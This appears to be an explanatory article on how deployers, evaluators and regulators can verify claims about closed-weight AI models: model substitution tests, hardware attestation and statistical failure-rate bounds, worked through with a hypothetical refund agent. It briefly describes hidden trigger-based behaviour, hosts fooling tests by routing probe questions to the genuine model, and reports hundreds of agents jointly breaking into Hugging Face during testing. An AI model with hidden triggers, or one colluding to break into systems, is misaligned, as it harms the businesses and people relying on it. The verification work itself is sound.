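# Overseeing closed-weight AI models from outside: what testing, application controls and third-party reviews can verify

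## What an outsider can see and control

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which determine what text the model produces for a given input. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with the right hardware can run, inspect and alter them. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and Anthropic with Claude. A model whose weights the company keeps private is a *closed-weight model*, and the company that trained it is its *vendor*.

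Most organisations that use a closed-weight model, or have to judge whether it is safe, can send it questions and read the answers but cannot look inside it. They still have to rely on claims about it, such as that it is the same model they tested last month or that it almost never makes a certain mistake. How far they can check these claims depends on what they can see, change and stop.

### A request and its reply

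Outsiders reach a closed-weight model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program can ask another for work. The *API endpoint* is the network address that receives requests for a named model. A *deployer* is an organisation that builds a vendor's model into its own product or work. One example is a hypothetical retailer that has built an agent on a closed-weight model to handle refund requests.

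Each time a customer writes, the retailer's software sends the endpoint a request containing the model's name, the conversation so far, settings such as how random the output should be, and a system prompt (standing instructions, here the retailer's refund policy). The software must send the whole conversation with every request because the service keeps no memory of the last one. Anthropic's *Messages*, a reference page for developers, describes such conversations as "stateless".

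The reply contains fairly little information. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* specifies an identifier, a time, the model's name, the generated message, the reason generation stopped, and a count of the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). With some models, a customer can also request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log probabilities. The vendor's server fills in the model's name as text, and nothing else in the reply proves that the name is correct. OpenAI provided a "fingerprint" field to help customers notice changes in the servers behind a model, but now marks it as deprecated.

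Sometimes the reply contains a *tool call* in place of an answer, which is a structured request for software to do something. The refund agent has tools to look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide that happens to list refunds among its own examples, describes the loop in five steps:

1. The application sends a request that includes a list of available tools.
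2. It receives a tool call with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, such as an order number and an amount.
3. It runs its own code with those inputs.
4. It sends the result back in a second request.
5. It receives a final answer, or more tool calls.

The third step is the important one. If a customer writes that a $340 coffee machine arrived broken, the model may well output a command to refund $340, but no money moves until the retailer's software acts on it. This software, called the *orchestration layer*, passes requests to the model and carries out or refuses the actions the model proposes. OpenAI's *Chat*, another reference page, warns that a model may produce malformed inputs or invent some, and advises developers to check them in code before running anything.

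Server tools are an exception that a deployer can easily miss. Anthropic runs these tools, such as web search, while the deployer runs client tools. The retailer can leave server tools out of its requests, but if it includes one, it cannot check the model's call before Anthropic executes it.

### The model and the system around it

The retailer's customers interact with more than the model itself. The vendor may filter inputs and outputs and add its own instructions. The retailer adds its system prompt, its tools and the control loop that links the requests together. The prompts, tools, memory and control loop through which a model runs, in a test or in a product, are usually called the *harness*.

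Suppose someone asks the refund agent for help breaking into a computer system, and the agent declines. The model may lack the skill, it may have been trained to refuse, the vendor's filter may have intervened, or the retailer's own prompt may forbid the topic. The reply sometimes contains a clue. OpenAI, for example, returns a specific stop reason when its filter has removed content. Usually, though, an outsider can't tell which cause applies. This matters because a model that was held back only by a filter could help with the break-in if the filter failed, while a model that lacks the skill still couldn't.

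The harness also affects how capable the model looks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context as the interaction grows. A harness that tracks progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler harness. So a test result applies to a specific configuration of model, settings, tools and safeguards, and does not necessarily hold for another. The retailer may learn little about its refund agent from a score the vendor publishes, because the agent runs in a harness the vendor has never tried.

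### Deployers, evaluators and regulators

The retailer sees only its own traffic. Unlike other outsiders, it runs the orchestration layer, so it can block an individual action before it happens.

Independent evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities and other risks, often before release. They work with whatever access the vendor grants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a survey of public reports, found that this access is inconsistent, that evaluators often cannot verify the information they receive, and that they get days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at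 least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Some evaluators get more access than a customer would. According to OpenAI, METR and Apollo have been able to read its models' reasoning traces, the records of intermediate reasoning during a test, since GPT-5.

On paper, a regulator can compel vendors to give access that other evaluators have to request. In May 2026 the European Commission still depended on vendors' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported then that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* recounts that the Commission's enforcement powers over vendors of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026, and that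 its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. If the answers fall short, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* covers access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that a draft of the detailed rules also named the model's weights and hosting infrastructure. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, vendors that refuse such access face fines.

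| Outsider | Can usually see | Can usually change | Can usually stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the retailer) | Its own requests and logs, the replies, and the tool calls in them | Its system prompt, tools and harness, and which model it asks for | Any tool call that its own software carries out |
| Independent evaluator | Replies to its tests, sometimes reasoning traces, and whatever documents the vendor shares | The test inputs and the test harness | Nothing; the vendor decides how to act on the findings |
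| Regulator (the European Commission) | Information and incident reports that the law obliges vendors to supply, and the model itself in a formal evaluation | Nothing in the running system directly | No single action as it happens; it can fine vendors that withhold access or mislead it |

The regulator's row lists legal powers, and practice lags behind them. In November 2026 the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that vendors do report incidents, but that the Commission has no overall view of them and had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) adds that the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been.

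### Degrees of access

The standard terms for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines them as follows.

*Black-box access* lets an outsider design inputs, send them to the model and analyse the outputs. *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as token probabilities or activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer). *White-box access* gives full access to weights, activations and gradients, and lets an outsider fine-tune the model (train it further). Gradients show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. By these definitions, a customer who asks for the 20 most likely tokens has a small amount of grey-box access.

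Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters, because the vendor controls the interface. In their list of audit techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters. Vendors that worry about theft could therefore, in principle, allow nearly every kind of inspection. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help an evaluator reconstruct parts of a model, though they think vendors can reduce this risk. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

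Researchers define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box some kinds of access that ordinary customers don't get, such as a version of the model without its safety training or an option to turn off the vendor's filters. Readers told that an evaluator had black-box access should therefore check which of these it included.

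Casper and colleagues use the term *outside-the-box access* for access to information about how the vendor built and deployed the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor can have this access without being able to query the model, or the reverse, and neither substitutes for the other. Charnock and colleagues think some flaws would remain very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who had the full training dataset.

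Researchers disagree about how useful black-box access is by itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, while Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient.

### Verification, evidence and the vendor's word

When people say that a claim about a model "has been verified", they sometimes mean that a test came out well and sometimes only that the vendor gave an assurance.

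A test result is evidence for a claim if the result is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

If a sound model always passes a test and a faulty one passes one time in 20, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 20. A person who began at even odds would end at 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent. If sound and faulty models pass equally often, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. It is easy to run such a test by accident. For example, a model that misbehaves only when an order note contains a certain phrase will pass every test that lacks the phrase.

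Verification is the extreme case, in which the result could not occur if the claim were false. It always rests on assumptions. For example, a proof that a piece of code blocks large payments assumes that no payment can take another route. But an outsider can list those assumptions and check each one, which isn't possible with a general impression that testing went well.

Drawing a conclusion from evidence also takes judgment. OpenAI distinguishes an "evaluation", which is a particular test, from an "assessment", which is the broader judgment of whether the evidence supports a claim. Professional reviewers go further and state a level of assurance for their conclusions.

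An outsider who accepts a vendor's word relies on the vendor's knowledge as well as its honesty. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a yes-or-no statement gives a conclusion without the data behind it. It still has some value, particularly where the law punishes falsehood, and according to Mondaq, vendors risk fines if they answer the AI Office's requests incorrectly or misleadingly. But penalties deter lies and do much less to prevent honest mistakes. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to ECO.

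### Five claims about a refund agent

Before the retailer lets its agent loose on customers, it wants someone to check five claims:

1. The endpoint serves the same model that the retailer tested.
2. The agent wrongly grants a refund in fewer than one in 1,000 refund requests.
3. The model lacks a named dangerous capability, in this case the ability to break into computer systems without human help.
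4. The model has no hidden conditional behaviour.
5. The agent pays no refund above 200 dollars without a staff member's approval.

A refund counts as wrong here if the retailer's written policy does not allow it. A model with hidden conditional behaviour acts normally until a trigger appears, perhaps an odd phrase in an order note, and then does something else, such as approving whatever the customer asks for. ECO reports that more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models worked together during testing to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so even a shop has some reason to worry about break-ins.

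The claims differ in who holds what needs to be checked. The 200-dollar limit applies to a payment that the retailer's own software makes, so the retailer can read the relevant code and fix it if it is wrong. The model's identity, its capacity for break-ins and any hidden behaviour all depend on weights on the vendor's servers, and the retailer has only the API and the vendor's statements as evidence. The rate of wrong refunds depends as much on the retailer's prompt, tools and customers as on the vendor's model. Even an honest vendor could not vouch for that rate, because it has never run this agent.

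## Whether the API serves the model it names

The first claim on the retailer's list is that the endpoint serves the same model that the retailer tested. "The same model" can mean three different things:

- *Same weights*: the server runs exactly the numbers that someone tested earlier.
- *Same output distribution*: for any input, every possible reply is as likely as it was before. A model normally draws each token at random from a set of weighted options, so one question can get many different replies, and a tester has to compare how often each occurs.
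- *Same version label*: the reply carries the expected name.

An API's model name does not prove which weights are running or what distribution of outputs they produce. A host can change the distribution while keeping the same weights by changing the sampling settings or adding a system prompt. Replies from different weights can also be too similar on a given set of questions for anyone to tell them apart.

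Many customers reach a model through a reseller or gateway, which can forward their requests to any server. Because model prices vary widely, a reseller can profit by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheap one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) calls this *substitution* if it happens on every request and *dilution* if it happens on only some. A *silent update* is a change to the weights or serving software without a change to the model's name.

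Honest hosts also differ in how they run the same model. They may round the weights to a shorter number format to save memory (*quantisation*) or use chips whose arithmetic rounds differently. They also choose sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

| What happened | Weights | Output distribution | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Different on every request | Different | Unchanged |
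| Dilution | Different on some requests | A mixture of two models | Unchanged |
| Silent update | Often different from some date on | Usually different from that date on | Unchanged |
| Quantisation | Rounded versions of the originals | Slightly different | Usually unchanged |
| Other chips, sampling settings or a hidden system prompt | The same | Anything from nearly identical to clearly different | Unchanged |

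Researchers disagree about which differences from the named model are cheating and which are honest variation, particularly when the difference is quantisation. A customer who cares about quantisation should specify the number format in the contract, since statistical tests can't show what the reseller promised.

### Comparing two piles of replies

The standard way to check for a difference in output distribution is a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted one to language models. It needs only text, and works as follows:

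1. The tester picks some prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. The tester collects replies from a reference known to be genuine and from the suspect endpoint, using the same settings, with perhaps ten replies per prompt from each.
3. A function called a kernel, k, scores how similar any two replies to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which both replies have the same token or character.
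4. The tester computes the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares similarity within each pile with similarity between the piles.
5. The tester shuffles all the replies into two random piles and computes the MMD again, perhaps 1,000 times. This shows how large the number gets by chance.
6. If the real value exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the distributions differ. An honest endpoint will fail such a test about one time in 20.

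With p and p′ standing for two replies from the reference, and q and q′ for two from the suspect, the formula is:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

E means the average over all such pairs. Suppose the retailer sends one borderline refund request many times and uses a kernel that equals 1 if two replies reach the same decision and 0 otherwise. The reference approves the refund 70 per cent of the time and the suspect 50 per cent. Two reference replies agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two suspect replies agree with probability 0.50, and a reference reply and a suspect reply agree with probability 0.50. The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the suspect also approved 70 per cent of the time, the MMD would be zero.

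In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test detected quantised and watermarked models a median of 77.4 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed from the published weights more than an entirely different model would have.

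A failed test doesn't reveal the cause. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five open-weight models fixed and changed only the system prompt. The MMD test reported a difference in 10 of 15 comparisons, and for three of the five models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to produce one. They also scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts' models, and found that 44 per cent departed from the model's official prompt format, in some cases by adding hidden instructions.

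Wang and colleagues count these 10 results as false alarms, but the test correctly detected a change in the output distribution, which is what it was built to do. The results show only that the test is a poor guide to whether the weights are the same.

A tester can make the test more tolerant by calibrating it against many honest configurations instead of one, but this makes substitution harder to detect. When Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *API-TAIL*, the test had no power to detect a host that sent 10 per cent of 200 requests to a substitute.

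### Four tests from 2026

Four newer methods look for signals that survive a change of system prompt or temperature, or that pick out individual odd replies.

Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF) tests a model with obscure factual questions that have numerical answers, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *KBF* that every model has a zone between the questions all models can answer and those it can only guess at. In this zone it repeatedly gives the same answer, often a wrong one, and other models tend to give different answers. The tester collects a few hundred such questions and their answers from the official endpoint, then repeats the questions to measure how often the answers change. For GPT-5.4, they changed 1.6 per cent of the time. The tester then puts the questions to the suspect endpoint and raises an alarm if the rate at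 which its answers differ from the stored ones exceeds a cautious upper bound on the official endpoint's own rate. The next section explains how to compute such bounds.

IRIS, by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, asks for random digits and strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and the patterns in their output differ from model to model. A classifier trained on the claimed model's strings marks any untypical reply as a *tell*. If the tester also has samples from the likely substitutes, IRIS can identify the substitute and estimate what share of the requests it handles.

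API-TAIL looks for a few odd replies in a batch as a sign of a substituted model, because legitimate settings shift the whole batch together. The tester runs each returned text through a copy of the claimed model and scores how surprising it is relative to what that model typically generates. The method then finds the single temperature that best centres the scores across the batch, which removes most of the shift. It counts the replies that still score above 3, roughly three standard deviations from typical, and compares that number with the counts from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

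AgentProv examines a model's tool calls and ignores the wording of its replies. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three for creating a calendar entry, and records which one it picks. Each model has stable preferences, which a hidden system prompt rarely changes. A full audit repeats 20 such choices 50 times each, for a total of 1,000 requests, and usually costs less than a dollar.

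| Method | What the tester needs | False alarms | Complete substitution | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | Access to a genuine endpoint | None in 16 retests of genuine endpoints, and none in 28 more in September 2026 | Caught all 155 swaps for a model of the same or a lower price tier | Caught 95% of the time once the substitute handled 15–55% of requests, depending on the pair |
| IRIS | Access to a genuine endpoint, and samples from other models | 1.7% | Ranked the substitute as more suspicious in 99% of comparisons within one model family | At 30%, caught 85% of the time on 218 of 272 model pairs; the other 54 were too alike |
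| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights | At most 6.9% on any of 26 ordinary honest endpoints | Not tested | At 10%, caught at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with 200 requests |
| AgentProv | Access to a genuine endpoint | None in 36 retests; 1 in 15 with an added system prompt | Caught all 630 swaps | Missed in two test pairs once the genuine model handled 40% or 50% of requests |

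Each method's inventors chose their own models and prompts, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. When Fang and colleagues ran IRIS themselves, it wrongly flagged 4 of 16 genuine endpoints, far more than its inventors report. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to choose some of the settings, so their figure may be too high. Still, it suggests that a retailer should try any such test on an endpoint it knows to be genuine before accusing anyone.

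The methods also differ in what they count as the same model. KBF accepted all nine quantised versions it was tested on, so it can help check whether a reseller has swapped GPT-5.4 for a cheaper model, but not whether a buyer paying for full precision is getting it. IRIS detected differences between 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving nominally the same open-weight model.

A dishonest host can evade testing by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices. It passed on the questions it had trained on but failed on new ones. Testers should therefore keep their questions private and replace them often. Fresh KBF questions for six leading models cost about seven dollars in total.

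### When only some replies come from a substitute

Dilution is much harder to catch than complete substitution because most of the replies are genuine. Suppose a reseller sends 5 per cent of the retailer's requests to a cheap model, and a probe (a test question) exposes that model half the time it is the one answering. Assume for now that the genuine model never triggers a false alarm. Each probe then has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 chance of exposing the substitute. The chance of at least one detection in m probes is:

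1 − (1 − 0.025)^m

This reaches 95 per cent at m = 119. Fifty probes would give only about a 72 per cent chance.

False alarms increase the number of probes the retailer needs. If the genuine model produces a reply that looks like a substitute's 1 per cent of the time, an honest reseller has about a 70 per cent chance of triggering at least one alarm in 119 probes, so the retailer can't treat one alarm as proof. To keep the risk of a wrongful accusation below 5 per cent, it has to wait for at least four alarms, which lowers the chance of catching a dishonest reseller to about 59 per cent. Raising it back to 95 per cent takes about 380 probes and a threshold of eight alarms.

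The retailer could instead look for a probe that gives fewer false alarms. To make an accusation after a single alarm in 119 probes, with the same 5 per cent risk of a false accusation, it would need a probe that raises an alarm on the genuine model less than once in about 2,300 tries.

The number of probes needed also depends on how much the two models' replies overlap. Zhang and colleagues show that halving the substitute's share of the traffic roughly doubles the number of probes needed if the substitute often gives replies that the genuine model almost never would, and quadruples it if the two models mostly give similar replies. Similar replies are a practical problem because the most tempting substitutes include close relatives of the advertised model. API-TAIL performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the model it was testing. On long replies from one deployment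 of that older release, it detected the substitution at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the older model handled a quarter of the requests.

This arithmetic assumes that each probe has an independent chance of reaching the substitute. Fang and colleagues point out that a host may route requests by customer account, time of day, load or content. A reseller that downgrades only at busy times will pass any number of probes sent when traffic is low. The retailer should therefore spread its probes across the day and send them through the same account and software as its real traffic.

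Even if an API serves the model it names, a weekly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will flag it two or three times a year on average, so it makes sense to repeat a failed test before complaining.

### The need for a trusted reference

Every method above compares the API being tested with a reference the tester already trusts. For an open-weight model, that reference can be a copy of the published weights. Customers can't use API-TAIL on a closed model, and the other three methods usually use the vendor's own endpoint as the reference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a closed model with no trusted reference can't be tested this way.

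This still allows two useful checks. One is to compare a reseller with the vendor. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models served through OpenRouter with the vendor's own and found no mismatch. Fang and colleagues tested eleven resale platforms and found that 12 of 42 endpoints differed from their references. Ten of the 12 claimed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the survey. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The low-priced version failed the comparison on five of them, and the higher-priced version failed on one. Fang and colleagues could not establish the causes, but the pattern is what one would expect if some sellers were saving money by serving something cheaper than the model they named.

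A customer can also compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. Fang and colleagues retested 16 models over several months and found all of them stable after seven weeks. After nine weeks, one of Alibaba's Qwen models disagreed with its earlier answers 7.8 per cent of the time, up from 1.7 per cent, and the same shift appeared on Alibaba's official API. After 179 days, 10 of 11 retested models still matched, but the disagreement rate of Z.AI's GLM-5 had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 per cent.

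The retailer can use the same approach for its own claim. On the day it approves the refund agent, it can save a few hundred replies to private questions and compare later replies against them. A pass would mean that the model's replies to those questions had not changed much, but it would not show that the weights were identical.

None of this shows that the vendor serves the version that evaluators tested. Suppose an independent evaluator tests a model in March, and the vendor releases a slightly different one under the same name in April. A retailer that compares the endpoint in May with the endpoint in April will find no difference. It will also find no difference between the vendor and an honest reseller, since both serve the April model. To detect the change, the retailer would need replies from the March version, which only the evaluator has.

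An evaluator could save a model's replies to a private set of questions before release and ask the same questions afterward, which would catch a crude swap. But evaluators sometimes test a version with its filters or safety training removed, so some difference is expected, and the evaluator would have to judge how large a difference would suggest a swap.

### Llama 4 on LMArena and Claude's bad August

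In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies from anonymous models. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. It then ranked the released version, which placed far lower.

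The entry's full name included the word "Experimental", which Meta's announcement also mentioned, so the label was not strictly false. But many readers thought the score belonged to the model they could download. Because Meta had published the weights, LMArena and anyone else could run the released model and compare the two. If Maverick had been closed, outsiders would have had only Meta's endpoint, and comparing that endpoint with itself would have shown no difference.

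The second case did not involve a different version of a model. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, attributed users' complaints about Claude's replies since August to three overlapping faults in its serving systems. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The third was a compiler bug that affected how the system picked the next token. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

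By Anthropic's account, these faults unintentionally changed the model's output distribution while its label stayed the same. The routing fault was also an accidental dilution, affecting 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, at the end of August. Even with a probe that detected a misrouted request half the time and gave no false positives, a customer would have needed about 750 probes for a 95 per cent chance of noticing the fault at the start, but only 36 in the worst hour.

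The probes wouldn't have been independent either. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users would have seen many bad replies and others none.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, so even an honest assurance from the company in mid-August that nothing was wrong would have been mistaken. A customer with a saved baseline might have detected the change first, but could not have told a routing bug from a deliberate downgrade and would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of the cause.

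### Evidence that needs the vendor's help

A vendor has to supply evidence beyond the reply to show which weights produced it. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs can provide that evidence most directly.

*Hardware attestation* uses a processor with a secret signing key built in by its manufacturer. When the server loads the model, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. The hash covers the software and, if the system is set up to include them, the weights. The processor signs the hash, and the customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

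If the customer's connection ends inside the protected part of that machine, the signature shows that the replies come from the software and weights with that hash. It doesn't show that the model is any good, and the customer has to trust the manufacturer and the security of its chips instead of the vendor.

The extra computation is fairly small because the processor runs the model once, as it would anyway, and adds encryption and a signature. The larger burden falls on the vendor, which must run its service on suitable machines, let someone examine the software that the hash covers, and publish new hashes with every update. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* that methods that rely on access to the provider's serving systems can conflict with privacy, safety and commercial secrecy.

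*Verifiable computation* relies on a mathematical proof instead of a trusted chip. The vendor publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. A customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The drawback is that proofs take a long time to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition model. By 2024, a system called zkLLM could produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. This is a great improvement, but it is still too slow for a customer waiting to hear about a refund. A vendor could instead produce proofs for a random sample of replies afterwards, provided it had to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the auditor would pick.

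Methods that need less computation give a weaker guarantee. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in which the provider and the verifier share the random seed used to sample a reply. A verifier who runs the same model with that seed should get almost the same tokens, since only small numerical differences remain. For a closed model, the verifier would need access to a trusted copy of the weights, perhaps on the vendor's premises. The retailer could not run this check itself, but an auditor with the de facto white-box access described earlier could.

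Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose a system called SUMMARK, in which a trusted auditor prepares a secret watermark for each approved model. The watermark makes certain words slightly more likely in the short summary of reasoning that some services show beside an answer, and the auditor later checks the summary for that pattern. The vendor has to cooperate at the start and use the watermark when it serves the model, but the auditor needs no access to the vendor's servers afterwards. The check covers only the summary, so a vendor could write the summary with the approved model and the answer with a cheaper one.

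Attestation and proofs tie a reply to particular weights, but a customer also needs to know that an evaluator tested those weights. The evaluator would have to publish the tested model's hash or commitment with its findings. The retailer's software could then compare that value with the one from the live service, and a mismatch would show at once that the findings are about a different model. Filters, system prompts and sampling settings would also need to be recorded and compared, because a vendor can change the refund agent's behaviour through any of them without changing the weights.

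## How rare a failure can be shown to be

The second claim on the retailer's list is that its agent wrongly grants fewer than one in 1,000 refund requests. The retailer can test this without the vendor's help by sending the agent realistic requests, having someone compare each decision with the written refund policy, and counting the failures.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose the agent passes all of n tests. If its true failure rate is p, it passes any single test with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

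(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is almost exactly 3/n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes how they use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had.

For 3,000 clean tests the exact bound is 0.0998 per cent, just inside the retailer's limit of one in 1,000. But the tests can't rule out a rate that high, which would mean about 10,000 wrong refunds in 10 million requests. The agent would have to pass about 3 million tests to bring the bound down to one in a million. A person grading one reply a minute would need 50,000 hours to check them.

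The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were one in 1,000 or worse, 3,000 tests would produce no failures at most about 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the agent meets the limit, which also depends on what the retailer believed before testing. However, a retailer that initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely would reach practically the same bound. For 99 per cent confidence, a retailer needs about 4,600 tests without a failure.

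A good agent can fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, ten times better than the claim requires, it still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 tests. The retailer can allow for this by planning a longer run. The bound is then the failure rate at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. To keep the bound under one in 1,000, the retailer needs about 4,700 tests if there is one failure and about 6,300 if there are two.

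However, the retailer has to set the number of tests and the permitted failures in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 1,000, and after each failed run the retailer adjusts the prompt without effect and starts again. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten runs passes is about 40 per cent.

### What the bound takes for granted

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the agent will receive, that their results are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the grader makes no mistakes.

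Test requests written by the retailer's own staff are not a random sample of what customers write. Suppose 1 per cent of customers write in a language that nobody tested, and the agent wrongly refunds a fifth of them. Those customers alone would produce an overall failure rate of 0.2 per cent, twice the limit, and the agent could still pass 3,000 tests in English.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often a model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used another model to reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in 8 million tries. For one rewording of that question, the estimate was 28 per cent. A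 newer model handling refunds may be less sensitive to wording, but the retailer would have to check. The best test questions would be a random sample of real customer messages, perhaps collected during a trial period in which staff approve every refund, though even these may not resemble the messages that arrive after Christmas.

Independence fails when many tests are versions of the same case. A retailer might reach 3,000 tests by writing 100 situations and rewording each one 30 times. If the agent always treats the 30 versions alike, the retailer has really run 100 tests, and the bound is nearly 3 per cent. Usually the versions agree only in part. A standard approximation for the effective number of tests is:

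effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each situation and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 30 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 tests provide as much information as about 770 independent tests, and the bound rises to roughly 0.4 per cent.

When a sample contains some failures, a tester can estimate the effect of such clustering from the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, did this by repeatedly redrawing whole papers, each with all its reviews, and recalculating the result. This doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because the redrawn samples contain none either. The retailer would do better to write more situations and fewer versions of each.

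A test result holds only for the configuration tested, so strictly speaking, any change to the model, system prompt, returns policy or tools resets the count of clean tests to zero. A retailer that edits its prompt every week would need 3,000 new tests each time, which is hardly practical if people have to grade them.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The obvious solution is to let another language model do the grading, but this grader will make mistakes of its own. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of correct decisions that it passes. The rate of flags is therefore:

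observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the retailer's grader has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent, and flags 0.6 per cent of the agent's decisions. The true failure rate is then about (0.006 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.795, or 0.13 per cent. In 3,000 tests, the grader would have raised 18 flags, about 15 of them false alarms and three real failures. It would probably have missed one more failure.

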